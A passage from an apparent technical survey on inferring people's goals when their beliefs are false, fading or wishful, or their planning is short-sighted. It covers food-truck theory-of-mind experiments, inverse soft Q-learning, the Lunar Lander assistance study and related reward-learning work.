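    weight = prior(goal) * prior(b)
    for every recorded step:
        update b by Bayes' rule on what he could see
        weight = weight * probability of his action, given b and the goal
rescale the weights so that they sum to 1
```

Sometimes the observer doesn't know the true state of the world either. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* handles this by also summing over the possible states of the world.

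### The food-truck studies

Baker and his co-authors tested whether people make such inferences. In their animations, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building usually hides one spot from him at first. In one scenario, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

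People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Working through what he believed at each step leads to the same answer. He walked past the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something better behind the building. He turned back once he could see the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for that one. The participants also judged that he had probably believed, falsely, that the Mexican truck was there. If the hidden spot is empty and he turns back, his path doesn't show which of the two missing trucks he was hoping for, and people's ratings for those two became indistinguishable.

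The 2011 experiment used 78 scenarios, which varied the buildings, the trucks present, the student's starting point and his path. Sixteen participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the hidden spot. In the model, he saw whatever was in his line of sight, apart from an occasional failure to notice something. Each truck could have one of seven reward levels, from −20 to 100, and each action subtracted 1.

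Baker and colleagues compared this model with two simpler versions, one in which the student knows where every truck is and one in which he has beliefs but never updates them. The full model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for the version with the all-knowing student, and 0.61 and 0.39 for the version without updating. These figures cover only the 54 scenarios in which the student finished his walk, because many participants found the unfinished ones confusing.

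Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, analysed what appear to be the same ratings, this time including the unfinished walks. They left out five scenarios in which the student took the longer route to look, a detour that made no sense under any belief or desire in the model. Those five scenarios had produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011.

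In a second experiment, 176 people online saw a walker's path but not the three food carts he was looking at. They knew how he ranked the carts and that his two favourites might be closed, and they had to work out where each cart was. In one scenario, the walker could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, and came back north to eat. Most people concluded that his second choice was in the north and his favourite in the west, which makes sense if his favourite was closed. If it had been open, he would have stayed there, and if he had found his third choice in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east.

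The correlations with people's ratings were as follows:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first two columns support the full model less strongly than they seem to. A formula based on motion cues, which uses only the direction the student moves and includes no mental states, predicted the belief ratings about as well, though its ten weights were fitted to those ratings and its predictions mostly fell into two clumps. The full model predicted desires well because it distinguished seven broad types of scenario, such as "checked behind the building and came back". Within a type, its predictions had almost no relation to people's desire ratings, but those ratings barely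 varied, so there was little to predict.

The hidden carts are a better test because Baker and colleagues hadn't designed the model for that task. The motion formula did clearly worse there, even with 48 fitted weights. But with only 19 paths, the estimates for the simpler models are rough, and the 95% interval for the motion formula runs from 0.10 to 0.83.

In both papers the model fitted beliefs less well than desires. The 2011 paper suggests this is because a hand moving towards a glass shows that the person wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass. This difference suits an observer who mainly wants to infer the goal and needs the beliefs only to do so.

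As in the 2009 maze study, the correlations measure only agreement with human judges. Baker and colleagues suggest that in this setting the judges would often be right about real people too, because walking to food is an ancient problem that people probably solve efficiently and expect others to solve efficiently too. They add that people may also assume efficient planning in situations where others plan badly. A model that copied human judges in those situations would also copy their errors.

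Researchers have since tried to apply the method to larger problems. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the same posterior over goals and beliefs for people searching for objects in containers, whose beliefs change as they look inside each one. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), other recent systems get the probability of each action from a language model, which avoids solving a planning problem for every hypothesis.

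### Beliefs that go wrong through forgetting

Harold and the student remember everything they have seen, but people can also hold false beliefs because they forget. Someone who held their phone an hour ago may still look for it in the wrong rooms. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who has a faulty memory but acts well given what they remember.

The user stores a list of past observations, and at each step each stored sighting of an important object has a probability θ of being lost. Here θ is only the forgetting rate. The user then applies Bayes' rule to the observations that remain. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 60% chance of lasting one step and a 22% chance of lasting three. The user has to recompute the belief from all the remaining observations at each step, rather than update the previous belief with the new observation as an ordinary Bayesian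 can, because some of the sightings behind the previous belief may have been lost.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated T-shaped maze. The user starts in a corridor and sees only the squares next to its own. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward for reaching the arm at the top that has the same object, with more for getting there quickly. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1, which led to quite different behaviour:

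- With perfect memory, the user steps down, looks once and goes to the correct arm.
- At θ = 0.4, it stays for several looks, so that at least one is likely to survive.
- At θ = 0.7, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- At θ = 1, it doesn't look at all and picks an arm at random.

An observer who assumed that the user had perfect memory would misread most of this behavior. The observer would interpret going back as a change of mind, and picking an arm without looking as a sign that the user doesn't care which arm it reaches.

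The observer has to estimate the forgetting rate, which stays fixed, together with the contents of the user's memory, which change at every step. Considering every possible memory quickly becomes impossible, because the amount of computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*, which replaces the full set of possibilities with a sample of guesses, or particles, at two levels. Each outer particle is a guess at θ. Attached to it is a set of inner particles, each a guess at what a user with that θ now remembers. After each observed action, the filter

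1. moves every inner memory forward one step, adding the latest observation and randomly losing items at the rate θ;
2. works out what a user with that memory would believe;
3. looks up, in the policy trained for that θ, the probability that a user with this belief would take the observed action;
4. multiplies the weight of each inner particle by that probability, and the weight of each outer particle by the average over its inner particles.

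For example, take two equally likely guesses, θ = 0 and θ = 0.7, with three imagined memories each. The user has seen the ball, set off, and now turns back. Suppose a user who remembers the ball turns back with probability 0.02, and one who has forgotten it does so with probability 0.9. Under θ = 0, all three memories still contain the ball, so the average probability of turning back is 0.02. Under θ = 0.7, suppose two of the three no longer contain it, so the average is about 0.61. The odds on θ = 0.7 are now 30 to 1. Within that guess, the two memories without the ball have 99% of the weight, so turning back also indicates that the user has forgotten the ball at this moment.

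In the simulations, the filter observed users for 100 steps, spread over several runs through the maze. The final estimate of θ was off by about 0.009 on average across all 11 forgetting rates and five random seeds. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. In a run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with those rates often behave alike.

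An extended version, *More Than Irrational* (2025), reports slower and less accurate estimates at the noisiest setting tested. Its main text and appendix define the noise parameter in opposite directions, so it is unclear how noisy that setting was. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant to use the estimates. The assistant mostly left users with good memories alone, gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some direct advice, and told the most forgetful users which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

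The conditions favoured the filter. The simulated users' forgetting matched the filter's model of it, and their true θ was always one of the 11 candidates. The filter was also given the layout of the maze, the effects of actions, everything the user had seen and the user's goal. The result therefore shows that an observer can recover a memory limit when the goal is known, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Inferring the goal as well would require a trained policy for every combination of goal and forgetting rate, and some combinations would be hard to tell apart. For example, a user who picks an arm without looking may have either no memory or no preference between the arms.

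The users in the model also plan around their own forgetting, much as a sophisticated discounter plans around temptation. The model has no setting for people who trust their memory too much and don't write things down, as real people often do.

### Wishful belief

In all these models, the demonstrator can be badly informed or forgetful, but never believes something because they want it to be true. The observer's prior treats the demonstrator's desires and initial beliefs as independent, and after that only observations and memory lapses change the beliefs. In *So Good It Has to Be True*, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017) asked whether people make the same assumptions when they reason about each other.

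In the first experiment, 40 people watched a character called Josh play a game in which a marble falls through rows of pegs into one of two bins. A spinner decided whether Josh would win or lose a dollar if the marble landed in a particular bin. Participants thought Josh would overrate the chance of winning and underrate the chance of losing. Another 40 people played the game themselves, and the money had no detectable effect on their estimates.

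In the second experiment, 120 people read about a well-informed student who had bet on a football match. His bet on a team did less to persuade them that the team would win if he was a fan of that team than if he was neutral, and more if he supported the opposing side. Sterling, Chandra, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that liars rely on the same expectation, that people's desires influence their beliefs, when they tell people what they want to hear.

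Human judges assume that people's desires influence their beliefs, but in the marble game this assumption was wrong. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman acknowledge that the wider evidence for wishful thinking is mixed. Adding wishful thinking to the catalogue would probably make the model's judgements more like those of human judges, but might make them less accurate.

A wishful starting belief is easy to add to the model. Suppose that Harold thinks the library is open with probability 0.8 if he wants to go there and 0.5 if he doesn't. A step towards the library then raises the probability that he wants to go there to 0.88, compared with 0.83 if the model ignores the link between desire and belief. Walking away lowers it to 0.22 instead of 0.36. In this example, at least, ignoring the link causes only limited error.

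Wishful *updating* is a bigger problem. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) lists optimism and pessimism among the systematic flaws in people's mental models that softmax planning leaves out. Harold might read the "closed" notice, decide that it must be left over from last week, and try the door anyway. An observer who models Harold's beliefs with Bayes' rule will assume that he now knows the library is shut. Under that assumption, Harold has a 0.1 probability of trying the door whatever he wants, so the attempt doesn't change the observer's estimate of his goal, although most people would take it as a sign of how badly he wants to get in. If the observer has also considered the night drop box as a possible goal, the estimate will shift towards that.

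The modeller could add a parameter for how far Harold discounts unwelcome evidence. But the more discounting the modeller allows, the less Harold's actions reveal about what he has seen. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman note the extreme case of a fan so wishful that he would bet on his team whatever had happened in its earlier matches.

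## Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Harold was wrong about the library, but each step he took carried him where he expected. Other people know where everything is but are wrong about what their actions will do. A driver brakes on ice expecting the car to stop, and it skids. A tennis player expects a stroke to clear the net, and the ball goes into it. In a Markov decision process, these people know the state but are mistaken about the transition function T. A demonstrator's *internal dynamics* are the version of T they believe in, which may differ from the real one.

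*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method of goal inference based on the idea that a failed action may be close to the best choice in the world as the demonstrator imagines it. If the observer can work out what that imagined world is like, even failed actions become good evidence about the goal.

### Two keys the wrong way round

Suppose a user drives a cart along a track with two keys, L for left and R for right, but has them mixed up. Target A is at the left end and target B is at the right end. As with the walker in the first section, let α = 1, and let a step that the user expects to lead towards the target be worth 1 more than a step they expect to lead away from it. The user wants B, so with probability 0.73 they press L, which moves the cart left.

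An observer who assumes the user knows the keys will see three presses of L and put the odds at 20 to 1 in favor of A. Allowing for more random error doesn't help, because this user presses L as reliably as someone who knows the keys and wants A.

If the observer now allows a 10% chance that the user has the keys mixed up, the probability of A reaches 0.86 after three presses and never rises above 0.9, the prior probability that the user knows the keys. "Wants A and knows the keys" predicts the same presses as "wants B and has them mixed up", so more driving doesn't change the odds between the two.

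The observer can learn more by first setting a task with a known goal. Suppose the observer asks the user to drive to B, and the user presses L six times. Someone who has the keys mixed up is 2.7 times as likely to make each press as someone who doesn't, so the probability of a mix-up rises from 0.1 to 0.98. If the user then presses L three times on the way to an unknown target, the observer can give B a probability of 0.93.

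### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, does the same for larger problems, where the observer can't list every possible misunderstanding. It uses a variant of softmax choice:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = the average, over next states s′ drawn from T, of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log of the sum, over all actions a, of exp(Q(s, a))

Here π is the choice probability and R is the reward function, which earlier sections wrote as C and U. γ is an exponential discount factor, and T is the internal dynamics. The second line is the *soft Bellman equation*. The soft Q-function, Q, replaces the EU of earlier sections but counts future value slightly differently. If the next two actions are worth 3 and 1, a softmax planner gets 2.76 on average, whereas V is 3.13 because it includes a bonus of 0.37 for keeping options open.

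Economists use the same equations for a different reason. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equations also describe people who always choose what is best for them, given passing circumstances that the observer can't see.

In training, the observer knows the rewards and has a record of the user's actions. The unknowns are T and a Q-function for each task. If a guess at T doesn't match a guess at Q, the two sides of the soft Bellman equation differ by the *Bellman error*:

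δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The algorithm adjusts all the guesses together to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = − Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small when Q makes them likely. The second runs over every state and action in every training task, and the constant ρ sets its weight. Without the second sum, the algorithm could pick any Q that fitted the actions and would learn nothing about T. Each task has its own Q because its rewards are different, but all the tasks share one T because the user has the same beliefs in all of them.

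This takes much less computation than the Bayesian recipe, but it gives the observer only a single best-fitting T, with no measure of how plausible the alternatives are. When the state space is continuous, the algorithm can't check the Bellman error at every state, so it checks a random sample. It also assumes that the user expects each action to have one definite result.

Once the observer has T, it can use T in two ways on tasks with unknown goals. One is to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but with T in place of the real dynamics when predicting what the demonstrator would do. The other is to help the user directly. Whenever the user presses a key, the assistant works out which next state they expected and takes the real action that comes closest to producing it. For the cart driver, the assistant would respond to L by moving the cart right, without needing to know the target.

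### Why one training task is not enough

Suppose the only training task is to reach B. If the user has the keys mixed up, each press of L has a probability of 0.73. If the user instead expects L to carry the cart straight to B, L is worth 5 more than R, and the probability rises to 0.99. The second explanation is absurd, yet it fits the record better than the first, which is true. It is also useless for a new task, because it implies that the user expects every press of L to land the cart on B, whatever their goal.

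Reddy and colleagues point out that this can happen with any single training task, because the observer can explain the user's actions by supposing that the user always expected them to lead to the best possible state for that task.

One remedy is to train on several tasks. On a grid, a user who believes that a key moves them one square to the right will press it for many different targets to the right. That belief explains every press, whereas a belief that the key jumps the user to a particular square explains the presses badly, because no single square is the best landing place for all the targets.

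The other remedy is a prior that keeps the internal dynamics close to the real ones. Reddy and colleagues' *action intent prior* assumes that the user expects each key to do something that one of the real actions could do in that state. The algorithm then only has to learn which action the user means by each key. This rules out jumps, since no real key produces one. It also rules out some mistakes that people do make. For example, people often underestimate inertia and expect a moving object to stop as soon as they stop pushing it, usually without having confused one key with another.

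### Tests on simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One simulated user had the four direction keys scrambled the same way in every square, and another had them scrambled differently in different squares. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. Its estimates of what the users expected the keys to do were more accurate with more training tasks and for the user with the consistent scrambling. The action intent prior helped with that user but had mixed effects with the other.

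The second test involved inertia. The simulated user pushed an object around a square with arrow keys. Each push really changed the object's velocity, but the user believed that it changed only the position. Unassisted, this user circled the target or flew out of bounds. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the algorithm recovered the belief exactly:

| | Real value | User's belief | Estimate |
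|---|---|---|---|
| Share of velocity kept at the next step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of a push on velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of a push on position | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a third test, Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid with consistently scrambled keys and tried to infer the user's rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the keys, failed to recover them. The same algorithm recovered the rewards accurately when the researchers gave it the internal dynamics they had learned on other tasks.

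Milder mistakes cause smaller errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction. The error was small when this mistake hardly changed their behaviour, and grew as their behaviour changed more.

All these simulated users planned almost perfectly under their mistaken beliefs, just as the method assumes. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that people's errors are of this kind.

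### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

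Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the physics of the game. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings as candidates for the physics the players might have believed the game followed. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings. The players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game, where the forces are weaker, and the players often crashed in the real one. The assistant therefore fired the thrusters so that the craft moved more as it would have in the slower game.

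With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them to keep it steady. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
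| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The assistance clearly worked, but it is less clear that this was because the players had false beliefs about the game. Someone who knows how the craft falls but reacts too slowly would crash in much the same way, and would also do better if the craft moved more slowly. Without assistance, players leaned towards agreeing that they understood the physics, which fits slow reactions at least as well as false beliefs. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance. Comparing it with a simple stabiliser that slowed the craft for everyone would have shown whether modelling the players' beliefs added anything.

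Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with, and so plan with a simpler version. An assistant could treat such a person just like someone with a false belief. But telling them the facts wouldn't help, because they already know them.

The researchers trained each player's assistant on the unassisted play of earlier participants. When they later fitted a model to each player's own rounds, they got the same model every time. Perhaps everyone misjudged the game in the same way, or perhaps the method was too coarse to pick up individual differences.

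### Other failings, learning and unknown goals

The slow players illustrate a general problem with inverse soft Q-learning. The method assumes that people plan almost perfectly under their internal dynamics, so it attributes every systematic failing to a false belief. Suppose an observer correctly assumes that Fred values his health above smoking. The method could then explain his daily cigarette only by a false belief about the harm it does, but Fred has no such belief.

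The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive, and the lander players tended to deny that they improved without assistance. But the cart driver would soon notice that L moves the cart left. Suppose they learn the keys after the training task and then set off for A. After three presses of L, the observer, still 98% sure of the mix-up, would wrongly give B a probability of 0.93. To avoid this, the observer would have to replay the driver's learning, as it replayed Harold's changing beliefs, and that would require a model of how people learn the effects of their actions.

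The third assumption is that the observer knows the rewards in the training tasks. An experimenter can ask players to land between the flags, but a player who enjoys diving at the ground will look like one who underestimates gravity. Outside a laboratory, there may be no tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct internal dynamics is then usually too difficult.

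### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) introduces SERD, a method that jointly estimates the reward function, the real dynamics and the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics. SERD looks for the values that make the recorded actions and their results most likely.

The demonstrator's choices can reveal the effects of actions that the observer never sees. If a walker who knows the area always goes round a forest, the forest is probably slow going. In Herman and colleagues' simulation, a move succeeded 80% of the time in open country and only 30% of the time in the forest. SERD, which estimates rewards and dynamics together, needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that estimated the dynamics first. But the experiment assumed that the walker's beliefs were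 correct, so it didn't test whether SERD could detect false ones.

The forest example also shows why these mistaken beliefs are hard to detect. The walker might dislike forests, or might wrongly believe that this one is impassable. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same ambiguity as in Harold's walk to the library. An observer who can adjust both rewards and beliefs can't tell a high reward from false optimism. Reddy and colleagues had a version of SERD learn rewards and beliefs together from users with scrambled keys. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which had learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

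Wei and colleagues add a prior that favours accurate beliefs, with a weight λ that sets the prior's strength. They tested the method on a small grid where a walker heading for the top right corner could move only up, down, left or right. With λ = 0.001, the estimated dynamics included many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal, and the method gave only a 0.21 probability that the correct corner was the target. With λ = 0.5, the estimated dynamics included fewer of these moves and the probability rose to 0.43.

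A strong prior works well here because this walker made no mistakes about how the grid worked. For the cart driver, the same prior would push the observer back towards assuming that the user knows the keys. Wei and colleagues leave choosing a suitable prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate people's rewards and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, although avoiding it was sensible. In their model, people rate a robot by how closely its actions match what they would do in its place, given their own beliefs about it. The rating, as a fraction of the maximum, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person would have taken each of the robot's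 actions. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the rating is 43% of the maximum.

Gong and Zhang simulated raters who had up and down reversed, and raters who had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower is better:

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 |
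| A version of SERD | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred nearly the opposite of what the raters wanted.

In a small online study, Gong and Zhang had people rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a robot on wheels, with 12 usable responses in each group. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, but it was actually less likely to. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. Gong and Zhang's method inferred this greater concern from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the groups were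 small and a random guess about which robot people cared more about keeping dry would be right half the time.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that many combinations of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings, and that their method relies on its priors to choose between them. Oddly, their rating model compares the robot's actions with those the person would have chosen but ignores where the actions led. A rater who mixes up the "up" and "down" actions would therefore praise a robot for moving away from the goal, even while watching it do so.

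### Choosing between outcomes

Someone who watches what happens can judge the result directly, even if they would have predicted a different one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use this to separate goals from beliefs. In their setting, a person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person scores each clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward in the clip plus the value V that they expect to follow from its last state:

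score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(last state)

The function r describes the person's goals, and all their beliefs about the future go into V. The probability of choosing a clip follows the softmax rule with α = 1.

Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of a row numbered 0 to 5. Reaching the treasure on square 5 earns 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. In clip A the robot moves left to square 0, and in clip B it moves right to square 3. A person scores each clip by adding the points from the clip to the points they expect afterwards. Someone who knows the row expects five more steps after clip A and two more after clip B, so they score A at −1 + 5 = 4 and B at −2 + 8 = 6, and prefer B. Someone who wrongly thinks the row wraps round, so that one more step left from square 0 reaches the treasure, scores A at −1 + 9 = 8 and B still at 6, and prefers A.

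An observer who assumes that both people know the row will conclude that the second person likes the left end. But suppose the observer shows them two clips that end on square 0, one after a single step and one after three. Both clips end in the same state, so its value cancels out, and each person prefers the shorter clip with probability 0.88. The observer can infer the rewards from comparisons like this, and then infer the beliefs from clips that end in different places.

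Clips with the same ending aren't strictly necessary. Marklund and Van Roy prove that any pair of r and V that matches all of a person's preferences between clips contains an r that correctly expresses their long-run goals. The proof needs two conditions:

- Some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures.
- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine these futures in the same way for every clip, and expect a clip's influence on how often each state occurs to fade in the long run.

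They also simulated two people with the same goal on a 25-square grid, one of whom believed that the edges wrapped round. The method recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, even when no pair of clips ended in the same square. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same square.

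Inverse reinforcement learning lacks this advantage, as Marklund and Van Roy point out, because an action alone doesn't show whether the person got what they wanted. Learning from people's judgments of clips still depends on how they judge. If they ignore the future and add up only the rewards they see, the method still works, with V equal to zero. But if they judge each action by how close it came to the best one available, and have false beliefs about what actions do, the method can infer the wrong goals. Gong and Zhang's raters judge in roughly this way.

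In a study reported by Dandekar (2025) in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback better.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students, which Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery and Elfie might fall. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie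 replan. Those who read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the edge, although the goal was the same. An observer who thought everyone knew the ground was stable would wrongly conclude that these people preferred longer routes for their own sake.

The size of the effect didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback. The instructions changed how likely people thought a fall was, which accounted for a shift in their feedback of about 0.6 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and 0.3 when they showed ice. The instructions also shifted feedback by a further 0.5 for grass and 0.7 for ice in other ways, which might include people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

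Participants saw only Elfie's planned routes and never watched her walk them. Marklund and Van Roy's result doesn't apply directly to their judgements, because a route drawn along a cliff doesn't show whether she falls. Letting people watch her walk might also correct their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. Someone who thinks the edge is slippery may never let Elfie go near it, and so never find out that it is safe.

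## Short horizons and limited search

People can also fail without any false belief, because they don't think far enough ahead. For example, someone who steps outside to fetch the post may let the door shut behind them even though they know that it locks by itself and that the keys are in the kitchen, because they don't connect the two facts in time.

The best action now can depend on everything that might follow, and nobody can consider all of that. Modellers have limited the planner in three ways:

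- With a *reward cut-off*, the planner ignores any reward that lies too many steps ahead.
- With a *learning cut-off*, the planner counts all future rewards but assumes that it will soon stop learning.
- With a *search budget*, the planner can examine only so many possible situations before it has to act.

### Ignoring distant rewards

The reward cut-off comes from the online book by Evans and his co-authors. A planner with a horizon of C steps acts as if time will run out after those steps. It takes one action, moves the horizon one step on, and plans again. In the program from the first section, this changes one condition:

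```
worth(state, action, delay):
    total = reward(state, action)
    if there is more to come and delay + 1 < C:
        imagine the next state
        imagine the next action, using choose(next state, delay + 1)
        add the average worth of what follows, at delay + 1
    return total
```

With C = 1, the planner considers only the immediate reward. Like a naive discounter, it mispredicts its future self, which will look further ahead than it now expects. It usually needs far less computation than a planner that works out everything in advance. It does well when good short-term steps lead to good long-term results, but badly when climbing a mountain that gets more and more exhausting until the summit, if the summit is beyond its horizon.

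An observer can't always tell a short horizon from hyperbolic discounting by watching a single choice. Suppose someone chooses between 5 points one step from now and 10 points four steps from now. With a horizon of two steps, they see only the 5 and take it. A hyperbolic discounter with discount rate k compares 5/(1+k) with 10/(1+4k), and also takes the 5 whenever k is above 0.5.

Now delay both rewards by another five steps and ask the person to commit to one of them in advance:

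| Planner | 5 at delay 1, or 10 at delay 4 | 5 at delay 6, or 10 at delay 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 2 | 5 | sees neither |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5 (2.5 against 2.0) | 10 (0.71 against 1.00) |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 5 (3.5 against 2.4) | 5 (0.59 against 0.40) |
| Patient, unlimited horizon | 10 | 10 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the 10 in the delayed choice for any value of k. The short-sighted planner has no preference, so under softmax choice it picks the 10 half the time. Seeing the 10 chosen once can therefore at most double the odds of hyperbolic discounting. Seeing it chosen ten times in a row could multiply them by about a thousand.

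The advance commitment matters too, because a discounter who is free to reconsider will switch to the 5 points once the delays have shrunk to 1 and 4, and both people will end up with the same 5 points.

A somewhat longer horizon produces a reversal in the opposite direction. Someone with a horizon of 5 takes the 10 when the delays are 1 and 4. If both rewards move two steps further away, this person takes the 5, because the 10 is now beyond the horizon. Adding the same delay to both rewards can switch a hyperbolic discounter from the smaller reward to the larger one, but never the other way.

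When someone pays for a commitment device, that is evidence against a short horizon, just as it is against the poor foresight that Gabaix and Laibson describe. Mathematically, though, a horizon is a discount curve that equals 1 up to the cut-off and 0 after it, so some theorems about discounting also apply to it.

### Expecting to stop learning

A planner with a learning cut-off cares about the whole future, but when it plans, it ignores how observations after the cut-off would change its beliefs. In reality, it keeps learning as usual.

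The book's example is a visitor to a foreign city who has no smartphone and is looking for a good restaurant. The visitor knows that restaurant A has a quality of 3. Restaurants D and E are some way off, and the visitor knows that one has a quality of 5 and the other 0, but not which. Anyone who walks up to a restaurant can tell how good it is from how busy it looks.

A perfect planner walks over to D and E, looks inside, and eats at the better one. Someone with a short learning cut-off assumes they won't be able to tell the two apart even after getting there. They therefore expect each to be worth 2.5 on average, less than A, so they settle for A or look at something closer. An observer who assumed they were a perfect planner might conclude that they dislike walking or have heard bad things about that part of town.

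The learning cut-off does much less harm in *bandit problems*, in which a person chooses repeatedly between a few options and learns about each by trying it. The person can try any option at the next choice, so even a cut-off of one step is long enough to take the value of trying it into account. According to the book, this kind of planning performs well on bandits in general and is optimal in certain special cases.

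The cut-off also resembles what people do. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compared several models with people's choices in a bandit task, trial by trial. The best-fitting model combined gradual forgetting with a partly short-sighted rule called the knowledge gradient. A person following this rule chooses as if the next observation were the last one they would learn from. Since the best-fitting model also needed forgetting, an observer who included only the cut-off would probably still misread some choices.

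### Never trying the champagne

The book uses a small bandit problem to show how a short horizon affects goal inference. One option always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person puts the probability of champagne at 0.3. They value champagne at 20 and getting nothing at 0. The observer knows all this and wants to find out how much the person values chocolate. On their first choice, the person takes the chocolate.

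Whether that was sensible depends on how many choices remain. Suppose they value chocolate at 12 and have ten choices. Taking chocolate every time gives 120. Trying the other option once, then sticking with whichever is better, gives an average of

0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (9 × 12) = 60 + 75.6 = 135.6

A perfect planner would therefore try it. But someone with a horizon of 3 expects 36 from the chocolate and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (2 × 12) = 34.8 from trying it, so they stay with the chocolate.

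The book compares an observer who assumes a perfect planner with one who also allows a reward cut-off of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 10 steps. The second observer starts with a probability of 0.4 on a horizon of 1. Both consider values for chocolate from 0 to 19, and 25. Working through these settings gives roughly the following average estimates after one choice of chocolate:

| Choices in total | Value of chocolate, perfect planning assumed | Value of chocolate, short horizon allowed | Horizon, short horizon allowed |
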